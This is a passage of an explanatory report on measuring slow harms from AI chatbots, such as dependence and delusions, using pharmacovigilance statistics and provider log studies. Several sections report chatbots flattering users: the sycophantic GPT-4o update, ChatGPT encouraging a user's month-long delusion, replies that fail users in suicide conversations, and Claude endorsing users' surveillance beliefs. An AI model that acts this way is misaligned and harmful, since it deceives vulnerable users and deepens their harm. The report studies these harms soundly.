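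The choice of threshold matters more than the choice of statistic. Candore, Juhlin and colleagues tested 15 procedures on 220 products in seven databases and checked the results against a list of known drug reactions (*Comparison of Statistical Signal Detection Methods Within and Across Spontaneous Reporting Databases*, 2015). Performance depended strongly on the threshold, while changing the statistic made no appreciable difference to how well a procedure could perform.

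### Why the information component is shrunk

The IC formula adds 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts so that a tiny expected count doesn't turn one or two reports into a signal. A large database contains many pairs of products and events, and most pairs have an expected count close to zero. Suppose an analyst expects 0.1 reports of a rare delusion for a small app and finds one. Without the added halves, the IC would be log₂(1/0.1) = 3.3, a tenfold excess based on a single report. With them, it is log₂(1.5/0.6) = 1.3, and the lower limit is far below 0, so there is no signal.

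The same tenfold excess based on 100 reports, where the analyst expected 10, gives log₂(100.5/10.5) = 3.26. Adding 0.5 to each count pulls the result towards zero, which statisticians call *shrinkage*, but the effect is small here because the counts are large.

Shrinkage can also hide a real effect that has produced only a few reports, and it does not correct bias. Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025) stress in *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* that the interval around the IC accounts only for random variation. They illustrate the systematic errors with examples from VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database, which held nearly 40 million usable reports.

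### Publicity and masking

Suppose newspapers run stories about people who became dependent on assistant A. Forty more users, who were already dependent, recognise themselves and send in reports. A now has 80 dependence reports out of 440, and its PRR rises from 2.67 to 4.8, with an interval of about 3.5 to 6.7, although no more users have been harmed. Because the new interval excludes the old estimate, the rise could be mistaken for solid evidence that the product is getting worse.

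Coverage of chatbots in general would distort A's PRR much less. If it doubled the dependence reports for every assistant, A's PRR would be 2.5, close to its original value.

The best-known case of publicity bias in drug safety involves the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Until 1998, VigiBase held one report linking it to autism. In 1999, after a fraudulent study had claimed a link, there were 42 reports where 0.4 would have been expected, according to Fusaroli and colleagues. They suggest plotting the ratio of observed to expected reports over time, alongside warnings, court cases and other events that could affect reporting. For a chatbot, a ratio that had been climbing for months before the first newspaper story would be much more convincing evidence of harm than one that jumped the week after.

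Lawsuits can distort the figures even more. Fusaroli and colleagues found 886 reports of anhedonia, an inability to feel pleasure, for the cancer drug docetaxel, compared with an expected 101. Nearly all of them listed the same seven complaints, including hair loss and emotional distress, and probably came from a single court case. After the researchers removed reports with that combination, 67 remained, fewer than the 97 expected. Chatbot companies face lawsuits too, so analysts should look for batches of near-identical reports before they run the analysis.

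Publicity about one product can also hide a problem with another, an effect called *masking*. Starting from the original table, if newspapers had instead written about assistant B and prompted 200 extra dependence reports about it, the assistants other than A would have 260 dependence reports out of 1,800, or 14.4%. A's share would still be 10%, so its PRR would fall from 2.67 to 0.69 and its signal would disappear.

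In VigiBase, statins account for 43% of all reports of rhabdomyolysis, a severe breakdown of muscle. These reports raised the background reporting rate so much that the antidepressant venlafaxine showed no excess of rhabdomyolysis until 2010. With the statin reports removed, the excess was visible in 2003. An analyst of chatbot reports can check for the same effect by repeating the comparison without the most publicised product.

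### Too few products to compare

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a disproportionality analysis of chatbot reports. The 185 accounts in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* are about the closest thing to a suitable dataset, and they show how difficult such an analysis would be. ChatGPT appears in 126 of them (68%), followed by the companion service Character.AI in 15, Gemini in eight and Claude in seven.

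When one product dominates a database, the IC can barely detect a problem with it. ChatGPT accounts for 68% of reports, so even if every report of some harm involved ChatGPT, the observed count would be only 1/0.68 = 1.47 times the expected count, and the IC could not exceed 0.55.

The PRR has no such ceiling because it compares ChatGPT reports with all the others, but there are only 59 others. Raters found compulsive chatbot use in 24 of the 185 accounts. Suppose 20 of those 24 involved ChatGPT. The PRR would be 2.3, with an interval from 0.8 to 6.5, so even a ratio that high would be compatible with no difference.

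Databases of AI medical devices have the same problem. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found 943 adverse event reports linked to 823 American devices between 2010 and 2023. Most of the reports concerned two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor.

Larger collections of AI incidents come mostly from the news. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) gathers 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor. Such entries need extensive cleaning before anyone can count them. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues searched the same monitor for reports of chatbots encouraging self-harm or suicide, or failing to discourage it, and found 77 entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three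 individual cases remained.

Even in a large database, the choice of comparison products limits which harms the analysis can detect. Drug databases cover thousands of medicines with unrelated effects, so a side effect shared by a whole class, such as statins, still stands out. If every product in a database is a chatbot and all of them make people equally dependent, the PRR for dependence is 1 for every product. Adding social media apps and video games would make a harm common to all chatbots easier to see. But people also become dependent on games, so chatbots might look harmless only because the comparison products are just as bad.

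### Different users and different reporters

Companion apps probably attract lonelier people than general assistants do, which would inflate their proportional reporting ratios (PRRs). In a hypothetical example, 160 of a companion app's 200 reports come from people who were looking for company, compared with 100 of 1,000 reports for general assistants. For both kinds of product, dependence appears in 30% of the reports from people looking for company and 5% of the rest. Dependence therefore appears in 50 of the companion app's 200 reports (25%) and 75 of the assistants' 1,000 (7.5%). The PRR is 3.3 overall but 1 within each group of users.

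In drug research, *confounding by indication* occurs when the reason for taking a drug is linked to the reported event. Insulin seems to be associated with stroke, with 167 reports in VigiBase when 114 were expected. But diabetes raises the risk of stroke, and when Fusaroli and colleagues looked only at reports that gave diabetes as the reason for treatment, they found 81 reports of stroke with insulin when 166 were expected.

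Analysts of chatbot reports could likewise split them by reason for use, if the form records it. The split would be imperfect, since a report that doesn't mention loneliness may still come from a lonely person. Splitting can also create errors. The cancer drug pembrolizumab, which is known to damage the heart, has 359 reports of heart failure against 152 expected. Among serious reports alone, it has 261 against 291 expected, so the signal disappears. Patients on this drug are often so ill that even their minor complaints end up in serious reports, which makes heart failure a smaller share of those reports. An analyst who kept only chatbot reports involving a hospital stay could lose a real signal in the same way.

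Products may also differ in who reports on them. In the 185 accounts, relatives and friends wrote 71 of the 126 about ChatGPT but only two of the 15 about Character.AI. Isolation appeared in about 84% of second-hand reports and 31% of first-hand ones, calculated from the published figures, and the second-hand form asked about isolation directly. If both products isolated people equally, this difference in reporters would still lead to isolation appearing in about 61% of the ChatGPT reports and 38% of the Character.AI reports, a ratio of 1.6.

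### Vague categories

Drug reports use a medical dictionary with thousands of standard terms, and coding is still a common source of error. Some categories are too narrow to collect many reports. For the cancer treatment tisagenlecleucel, the term "respiratory tract infection" had three reports when two were expected, while a wider set of respiratory infections had 109 when 83 were expected. A broad category can also hide an excess of one specific condition. The psoriasis drug efalizumab showed no clear excess of nerve damage in general, but one kind, demyelinating polyneuropathy, had ten reports when two were expected.

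Chatbot harms have no comparable dictionary in general use, and even trained raters disagree about some of them. Two clinicians independently coded each of the 185 accounts. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 1.00 for death by suicide but only 0.52 for addiction and for delusions. The form for relatives listed "addictions" as a type of harm, but not dependence, loss of skill or a change in beliefs, so relatives had to report those under "other" or elsewhere on the form.

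Careless coding usually pulls the ratio towards 1. Suppose the coders of the original table miss half of the true dependence reports and wrongly label 5% of the remaining reports as dependence. A would then have 38 dependence reports out of 400, and the other assistants 107 out of 1,600. The PRR would drop from 2.67 to 1.42, with a lower limit just below 1, so a real difference would no longer count as a signal.

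### Why the ratio is not a risk

A could have a PRR of 2.67 even if its users were no more likely than other users to become dependent. Suppose A has 40 million users and the other assistants have 60 million. The original table's 40 dependence reports for A and 60 for the others then come to one per million users in each group. A's ratio is high only because its users send fewer reports about everything else, nine per million compared with about 26, which might be because A has fewer billing errors.

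Analysts can just as easily miss a real difference in risk. If assistant A caused twice as much of every kind of harm as its rivals, each harm would keep its usual share of A's reports, and every ratio would be 1. According to the review by pharmacologists, a few studies have found a weak correlation between these ratios and true relative risks, but only for drug reactions that were already known. Fusaroli and colleagues conclude that the ratio doesn't correspond to a relative risk even after analysts adjust for biases.

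Estimating a rate is better when usage figures exist. Mengesha and colleagues tried this for American users' conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They used OpenAI's published percentages and estimates of user numbers to put the total at about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 (60%) and 4 million in 2025 (about a third). The estimate assumes that OpenAI's percentages apply to every company's chatbot, and they gave only a 59% probability to their conclusion that exposure was growing while harm per conversation was falling. The figures also describe chatbots' replies, so they do not show how many users came to harm.

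### Criticism within drug safety

The FDA's database is free to download and the calculations are simple, so papers that consist of little more than a disproportionality analysis have multiplied. Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025) reports that about 100 studies mined this database in 2021 and about 600 did in 2024. Such studies made up nearly 60% of everything the journal *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* published in 2024. In July 2025 the journal stopped considering them unless its editors invited them. The publisher Frontiers now requires authors to confirm their results with independent data.

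Charles Khouri, a pharmacologist at Grenoble Alpes University Hospital, told Retraction Watch that many of these papers have no research question. With so many drugs and events to combine, a researcher can always find a high ratio somewhere. One paper presented pulmonary hypertension as a possible side effect of sildenafil, which doctors prescribe to treat that condition. Khouri also says that running several measures on the same table is redundant, which fits what Candore and colleagues found. The practice is still common. *Oral bowel cleansers and ischemic colitis risk*, for example, uses four measures.

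False alarms can do harm. Patients may stop taking a drug they need, and investigators may lose time they could have spent on real problems. A published ratio for "chatbot A and psychosis" would probably get far more attention than one for a bowel cleanser, and the publicity would bring in more reports about A and push the ratio higher.

None of these critics wants to abandon the method. Khouri credits such databases with perhaps 60 to 70% of the label changes made after a drug goes on sale. One analysis linked the diabetes drug pioglitazone to bladder cancer, later studies supported the link, and the label changed. In the podcast, Michele Fusaroli compares a high ratio to a fire alarm, because someone has to find out what set it off. He thinks banning the papers will only send them to other journals, and would rather require each one to review the individual cases and compare its findings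 with outside evidence.

Reading the cases can also reveal a problem that the ratio misses. The asthma drug montelukast has 31 reports of sensitivity to sunlight in VigiBase, fewer than the 37 expected. Reviewers still identified a signal in 2009 from 16 detailed reports. In four, the reaction went away when the patient stopped the drug, and in two of those it came back when the patient restarted. For harm that chatbots cause slowly, a dozen reports with dates, hours of use and what happened after stopping could be stronger evidence than a high ratio based on hundreds of one-line complaints.

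According to the pharmacologists' review, disproportionality analysis works best for rare, unpredictable reactions that are usually caused by a drug. Detecting modest rises in common conditions, such as loneliness, requires cohort studies and natural experiments.

### Testing reports as they arrive

A regulator would want to check the figures continually instead of waiting for a year's worth of reports, but each check is another opportunity for a false alarm. A test with a 5% false alarm rate on each check has about a 19% chance of raising at least one false alarm in ten checks of accumulating data. With enough checks, a false alarm is almost certain.

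*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to check after every report without this problem. For each group of people, the method tests whether the group's share of reports exceeds its share of users by more than a chosen factor, *β*. This requires knowing each group's share of the user population, but not the total number of users.

One version of the test works like a series of bets. In an invented example, teenagers are 10% of an assistant's users, and the regulator sets *β* at 2, so it wants an alarm only if teenagers account for more than 20% of the dependence reports. The test starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each new report:

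- If the report concerns a teenager, the stake is multiplied by 1.8.
- If it concerns anyone else, the stake is multiplied by 0.8.

When exactly 20% of reports concern teenagers, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 to at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks it. The regulator raises the alarm when the stake reaches 20. If teenagers really account for 40% of the reports, the alarm will typically take about 30 reports.

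Testing many groups at once makes false alarms more likely, so Dai and colleagues multiply the alarm level by the number of groups. With ten groups, the stake has to reach 200, which takes about 52 reports in the same example. In their own version, the size of each bet adapts to the reports seen so far, so the stake grows faster when a group really is over-represented.

Researchers tried the method on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and fed in the reports in the order they arrived in 2021. With *β* at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March. With *β* at 3, it flagged them after 80 reports, on 5 April. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 in May, around when regulators authorised a vaccine for the younger part of that age range. Later studies confirmed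 that young men were at the highest risk. The test had some benefit of hindsight, because the researchers already knew to look at myocarditis.

A group can be over-represented in reports without being at higher risk, since some groups report more readily than others. Dai and colleagues therefore assume a limit on over-reporting. If a group's reports per harm suffered are at most *b* times the average, then its risk is at least *β*/*b* times the average. A group flagged at *β* = 1.75 that over-reports by no more than 25% therefore has at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average risk. But *b* can't be determined from the reports alone. A burst of publicity about teenagers and chatbots could raise it well above 1.25, and the test would then flag teenagers even with no rise in harm.

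For chatbots, the groups could be defined by age, whether memory was switched on, or how long people had used the product. Providers have most of this information, but the public and regulators generally don't. Someone with two years of use has had far more time to become dependent than someone with two weeks, so each group's baseline should be its share of total time on the product rather than its share of accounts.

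### Comparing versions of one assistant

Comparing successive versions of one assistant would avoid some of the problems of comparing different products. Mostly the same people use the assistant before and after an update, they report through the same channel, and the brand attracts similar publicity. If the provider moves everyone to the new version at once, lonelier people can't pick the riskier one. A rise in the share of reports that describe dependence after an update would be a reason to look at what had changed.

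Slow harms make this comparison less reliable, because a harm may begin under one version and surface under another. Suppose version 4 makes some people dependent over about four months, version 5 makes nobody dependent, and the provider switches everyone to version 5 on 1 March. People who became dependent over the winter report it in the spring and name version 5, because that is what they are using, so version 5 gets the high ratio despite being harmless. Users attached to version 4 may also complain when it disappears, and those complaints would count against version 5 too.

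The 185 accounts show how hard it is to link harms to a particular model version. Of the 86 that gave a month for the start of the harm, most put it between April and September 2025. OpenAI released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April, but it also gave ChatGPT memory across conversations that month, and chatbot use was growing anyway. The support group began collecting accounts in August 2025, so recent events would have been fresher in people's minds. The form for relatives asked which platform the person used, but not which model. The median length of use was 12 months among the 64 accounts that gave one, long enough to span several versions.

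An analyst could avoid the carry-over by using only reports from people who started after the switch. But the analyst would then have to wait until those people had used the new version for as long as the harm takes to develop, and by then the provider may well have replaced that version.

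## Providers' analyses of conversation logs

A company that runs a chatbot holds much of the evidence that voluntary reports lack. Its logs include people who never complain and never see a doctor. They record each user's exposure, including the model version, memory setting and hours of use. Account identifiers let the company follow one person's conversations in chronological order. The company also knows how many people use the product, so it can calculate rates. Outsiders see this material only when users donate transcripts or the company publishes an analysis.

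Even a complete log covers only the user's conversations with the chatbot. It may include a message the user sent at three in the morning saying that nobody else understands them, but it can't show whether they have friends.

### Turning conversations into counts

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so providers use classifiers to label them. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) describes 25 classifiers that OpenAI built. Each gives a language model a piece of conversation and a written question, such as whether the assistant called the user by a pet name like "honey" or "sweetie". The model answers yes, no or unsure, and the researchers count the answers.

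Five broad classifiers look for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence. Twenty narrower ones look for particular cues, such as a user seeking support. A narrow classifier runs only if a related broad one flags the conversation. This saves a lot of computing because most conversations contain little emotion, but if the broad classifiers miss a relevant conversation, the narrow ones never check it.

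In the standard version, a conversation counts as positive if any message in it does. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of messages will wrongly flag about 10% of ten-message conversations and 87% of 200-message ones, so people who have longer conversations will look more emotional even if they aren't. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and for ChatGPT's live traffic they had the classifier judge each conversation as a whole.

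### Emotional use of ChatGPT's voice mode

OpenAI's study, with contributors from the MIT Media Lab, focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud. The researchers expected speech to bring out more emotion than text. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers gave positive results three to ten times as often for voice as for text.

The main analysis covered more than 3 million conversations from two groups of voice users, starting in late 2024. "Power users" had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of the voice mode on at least one day. The control group was a random sample of voice users. Power users' conversations triggered every classifier more often than the control group's, in some cases more than twice as often.

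The researchers also surveyed both groups through a pop-up on ChatGPT's website and received 4,076 responses. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group called it a friend. Among the about 400 respondents whose conversations were mostly in English, the only language the classifiers covered, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. This is some evidence that the labels correspond to something users would recognise.

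Phang and colleagues then looked more closely at about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English. The typical user triggered most classifiers in fewer than 1% of conversations, or never. Users in the top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people triggered a classifier in more than half of their conversations. An average over all 6,000 would not describe either group well.

The researchers followed these users for three months. For each user with at least 14 days of activity, they calculated the daily share of conversations that triggered a classifier and fitted a straight line to it. Most users' lines were flat or falling, but a small group had rising ones.

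Some of those rises could be chance. Suppose a user has one conversation a day for 14 days, and each conversation has a constant 20% chance of triggering the classifier. For about one such user in six, the fitted line will rise by 34 percentage points or more between the first day and the last. With five conversations a day, about one in six will show a rise of 15 points or more. Analysts could check for real drift by testing whether lines that rose in the first six weeks kept rising in the next six.

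The way users were selected may also have biased the trends downwards. People entered the group on a day of exceptionally heavy use, perhaps during a bad week, and such days are usually followed by more ordinary ones. A downward trend could therefore reflect recovery from a crisis unrelated to ChatGPT. Phang and colleagues note that they lacked the information to distinguish the model's influence from the effects of events in users' lives. They also ran a randomised trial alongside the log analysis.

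### OpenAI's weekly estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for all of ChatGPT.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

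The categories overlap, and the message figure for suicide uses a broader definition that includes implicit signs of suicidal thinking. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million.

The attachment category is the closest to emotional dependence. OpenAI's guide for its classifiers distinguishes healthy engagement from signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. A classifier can apply that test only to what the user mentions, so it would not flag someone who has stopped seeing friends but talks to ChatGPT only about cooking.

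OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of replies that did not fully comply with its policy by 65% in conversations about psychosis, mania or self-harm, and by about 80% in those involving emotional reliance. These figures describe ChatGPT's replies and do not measure whether its users were better off.

A later post, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million but did not update the three estimates. OpenAI had warned in October that its definitions and tools would keep changing and that later figures might not be comparable. If a future estimate for psychosis or mania were 0.10%, the difference from the earlier estimate could come entirely from a revised classifier. OpenAI could check this by running the old classifier on the new conversations and publishing both results.

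### Why rare signs are hard to count

A classifier for a rare sign can be very accurate and still be wrong most of the times it raises a flag. Suppose 0.07% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania. The classifier flags 90% of them, a proportion called its *sensitivity*. It correctly leaves 99% of everyone else unflagged, which is its *specificity*. Among a million users, the results would be:

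| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs present | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Signs absent | 9,993 | 989,307 | 999,300 |
| Total | 10,623 | 989,377 | 1,000,000 |

Only 630 of the 10,623 flags are correct, or about 6%. False alarms outnumber real cases because the classifier has 1,400 times as many chances to raise a false alarm as to catch a real case. The people wrongly flagged might include novelists, role-players, psychology students and people worried about a relative. OpenAI gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

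With 800 million users, this hypothetical classifier would produce about 8.5 million flags a week, far more than people could check. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that already can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

The raw share of flagged users, 1.06%, is also 15 times the true rate. An analyst who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for this:

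true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (1.0623% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.07%. But the correction works only if the analyst knows the false alarm rate almost exactly. An analyst who believed the rate was 0.95% would estimate that 0.13% of users showed signs, while one who believed it was 1.05% would estimate 0.01%.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the sensitivity or specificity of its classifiers. If 0.07% is the share of users it flagged, false alarms can't exceed 0.07% of users, so the specificity must be at least 99.93%. If OpenAI instead corrected a larger raw figure, the estimate depends on how precisely it measured its classifiers' errors. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly, so the 0.07% is best read as a rough indication of scale.

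### The same people or new ones

A weekly figure of 0.07% doesn't show how many people are affected over a year, or for how long. Suppose the classifier made no mistakes, and 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week for a year. The year's total would be 560,000 if the same people were unwell for all those months, but 29 million if everyone recovered within a week and new people took their place.

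Epidemiologists separate *prevalence*, the share of people who have a condition at a given time, from *incidence*, the rate at which new cases appear. When both are steady, the number of people affected equals the number of new cases per week times their average duration in weeks. A constant 560,000 affected people a week could consist of 56,000 new cases a week that last ten weeks each, or 280,000 that last two. A rise in prevalence could mean that more people are becoming ill or that the same number are staying ill for longer. Duration matters most for slow harm, but it can't be determined from weekly prevalence alone.

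Severe harm can even lower the figure, because someone who goes into hospital and stops using ChatGPT is not counted among the next week's users.

A provider could answer much of this by linking each account's results from week to week. It could then publish how many of this week's flagged users it had also flagged four and twelve weeks earlier, and how many were new. Linking would also help with false alarms. In the example above, a single flag is correct 6% of the time. If a user's signs lasted through two weeks and the classifier's mistakes in those weeks were unrelated, a flag in both weeks would be correct 85% of the time.

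Some of the classifier's false alarms repeat, for example when a novelist works on the same paranoid character for months. Flagging anyone who triggers the classifier even once in a year would be a poor rule. If each healthy user had a 1% chance of a false alarm each week, and the false alarms were independent, about 41% of these users would be flagged at least once in 52 weeks.

Allan Brooks spent nearly a month in a delusion that ChatGPT encouraged. Adler reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in Brooks's transcripts. A system that counted flags per account would have had far more evidence than one that considered each message separately.

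### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for a broader kind of harm, disempowerment. They consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the study mostly measured whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes, which it calls disempowerment potential.

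Its three categories follow the definition. *Reality distortion potential* is severe when the chatbot confirms a delusion or makes up information. *Value judgement distortion potential* arises when a user leaves moral questions to the chatbot, such as whether a partner is a bad person. *Action distortion potential* arises when a user hands over personal decisions, for example by asking for the exact words of a message to a partner. Belief drift would mostly fall under the first two categories.

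A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. That left 110,233 of 1,499,397 conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one's potential in every category as none, mild, moderate or severe.

Severe reality distortion potential was the most common severe rating, at 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1,140. The other two categories were each rated severe in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. Since software made up about 40% of the sample, the overall rate would be higher for a chatbot that people used less for programming.

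In most conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, the problem grew as the conversation went on. Claude usually contributed by endorsing something the user already believed, and rarely by inventing a claim. Some users sought confirmation that they were under surveillance and treated each reply as further proof. For privacy reasons, the researchers could examine only single conversations, so they couldn't see whether a user's belief was stronger or weaker the next day.

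Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of it. In 0.018%, users had taken actions that seemed not to reflect their values. Some regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted, and said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers think these rates are probably too low, because people who regret something may never return to tell the chatbot. But classifier errors could also make the rates too high, and the researchers had only a handful of positive examples to check against.

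The main ratings were tested on 50 conversations that a person had also rated, in seven respects each. Opus matched the person's rating exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. An error of one level is serious when counting severe cases, because it can turn a moderate case into a severe one.

Fifty conversations are also too few to confirm such a low rate. The 1,140 severe cases of reality distortion potential were about 1% of the conversations that passed the first screen. If Opus wrongly gave that rating to one in 200 of those conversations, nearly half the severe cases would be errors. By the rule of three, even if a test of 50 conversations found no mistakes, the error rate could be as high as 6%. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating their figures as precise.

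### Ratings and the rise over time

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

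Neither the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 nor the growing frequency of risky subjects can fully explain the increase. The timing fits the release, but the increase built up over several months, and the rate also rose within the risky subjects.

Another possibility is that different people began rating conversations, or that people began rating different experiences. In an invented example, users rate 1,000 conversations in a month. Fifty have disempowerment potential, and 400 are complaints about wrong answers. A better model then halves the wrong answers, so users rate 800 conversations, including the same 50. The rate rises from 5% to 6.25%, although nobody's experience of disempowerment has changed. Sharma and colleagues could not distinguish this kind of effect from a real increase in vulnerable users, or from users becoming more willing to confide in Claude.

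In all three categories, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. They also did so for conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Approval was below average only where users had made judgements or taken actions that weren't their own, probably because regret is one of the signs of these.

A thumbs-down can therefore reveal a harm that the user has noticed, but users usually don't notice belief drift. The comparison doesn't prove that disempowering replies earn higher ratings, since people who come to Claude for reassurance may rate any reply more generously. But a provider that used approval to look for belief drift could easily mistake its worst conversations for some of its best, much as OpenAI did in its A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o.

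### When the average changes and people don't

A rise like the one in Anthropic's data suggests that users are gradually changing, but new users can also change the average. In this invented example, a classifier for emotional reliance makes no errors, and nobody's behaviour changes.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Users who joined by January | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Users who joined later | None yet | 150 of 1,000 (15%) |
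| All users | 5% | 10% |

The overall rate doubles solely because different people are using the chatbot, but a newspaper could report that the chatbot was making people more dependent.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found this pattern in real conversations with Bing Copilot, a chatbot attached to Microsoft's search engine, from April to September 2024. They used one dataset, of about 1,000 random conversations from each day, to track overall changes in use. The other contained every conversation from 11,905 individuals. To study people from their first use onwards, the researchers left out anyone who had used Copilot in the preceding three months. They also deliberately sampled people with few, some and many active days, because a random sample would have contained very few frequent users.

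Over six months, simple factual questions fell from 62.4% of all conversations to 49.2%, while requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Users' messages also grew longer and more complex.

Individuals changed much less than overall use did. Hicke and Tomlinson divided each person's active days into four equal parts and compared the first with the last. The complexity of people's messages rose by 6% to 10%, and the share of tasks they completed rose by at most 2%. The corresponding changes in overall use were about three times as large. The average number of messages per conversation rose across Copilot but fell over time among people who used it on 11 to 25 days.

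The average changed because people who joined later behaved differently from the start. Frequent users had also behaved differently from other users early on, so they had mostly not developed their habits over time.

Changes in who uses ChatGPT could also shift OpenAI's weekly estimates. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) describes growth across age groups, among people with typically feminine names and into more countries. If these new users are more or less likely than existing users to show signs of attachment, the weekly rate will change even if no individual user does.

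Hicke and Tomlinson measured habits such as the type of task, its subject and the length of sentences, but not beliefs, loneliness or skill, so their findings are no evidence that slow harm is rare. Someone who asked Copilot about a quarrel with a sibling every week from April to September would look stable in this data, even if they had gone from being mildly annoyed to being certain that the sibling had betrayed them. The data also comes from users of a search product in 2024, who may not be representative of people who confide in a chatbot today.

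Averages can also hide individual drift, as Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge. If half the users become ten points more reliant and the other half ten points less, the average doesn't change. If one user in 100 rises by 30 points and the rest don't change, the average rises by 0.3 points. A provider looking for slow harm therefore needs to examine the spread of individual changes, especially the extremes, as Phang and colleagues did with their fitted lines.

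Outside researchers can't easily do these analyses with public data. The best-known public collection, WildChat, came from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson compared it with Copilot and found that its users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Among people active on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot, while creative writing made up 21.6% in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot. Many WildChat entries look like automated requests. WildChat has no user accounts, so researchers have to use scrambled IP addresses to guess which conversations came from the same person. A person's address changes when they move between networks, and several people may share one address.

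### Detecting emotional overreliance

Outsiders can also study donated transcripts. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, used conversations donated by adult users of the companion services Character.AI and Replika. After removing 41 transcripts that were purely role-play, they had 114 from 110 people.

The researchers defined 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, such as treating the chatbot as the only one who can meet a need, or letting it decide whether one's feelings are justified. Three to five people coded each transcript. At least one behaviour appeared in 72 of the 114 transcripts (63%), but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Five transcripts contained 61% of those messages, so here too a few people account for most of what a classifier would find.

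Nguyen and colleagues recorded harm separately from reliance and found harm in 12 transcripts. One user discussing a failing relationship was sad to be confiding in an AI because there seemed to be nobody else. Many people showed some of the behaviours without visible harm. The most common of the 14 behaviours was treating the chatbot as a real companion, and the researchers conclude that this alone may be a weak sign of risk.

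The researchers then tested whether three language models with downloadable weights could recognise each behaviour. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one combination of model and instructions met the study's standard for accuracy. This scoring is fairly generous, since the researchers tried many combinations and reported the best.

The behaviours were also far more common in the tests than they really are. Each test set contained one positive example for every four negative ones, whereas users claimed an exclusive bond with the chatbot in only 16 of 12,726 messages, or about one in 800. If a classifier had 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, about 96% of its flags for this behaviour would be correct in the test, but only about 10% would be correct in the full set of transcripts. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their results don't show how precise the classifiers would be in ordinary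 use. False alarms might be rarer in ordinary use because half of the negative examples in the tests were deliberately difficult, but only a test on ordinary conversations could establish that.

The models failed completely on the two rarest behaviours. One was a user's claim not to need other people, which occurred five times. The other was compulsive return, where someone keeps coming back despite wanting to stop, which the coders found only once. Compulsive return leaves little trace in the text unless the user mentions it, but it would show clearly in a record of when someone opens the app.

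Only 63 of the donors supplied usable dates and times, and half of their chat histories spanned about two and a half hours or less. Providers have the times of every user's sessions as far back as their logs go.

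## Privacy limits on following one user over time

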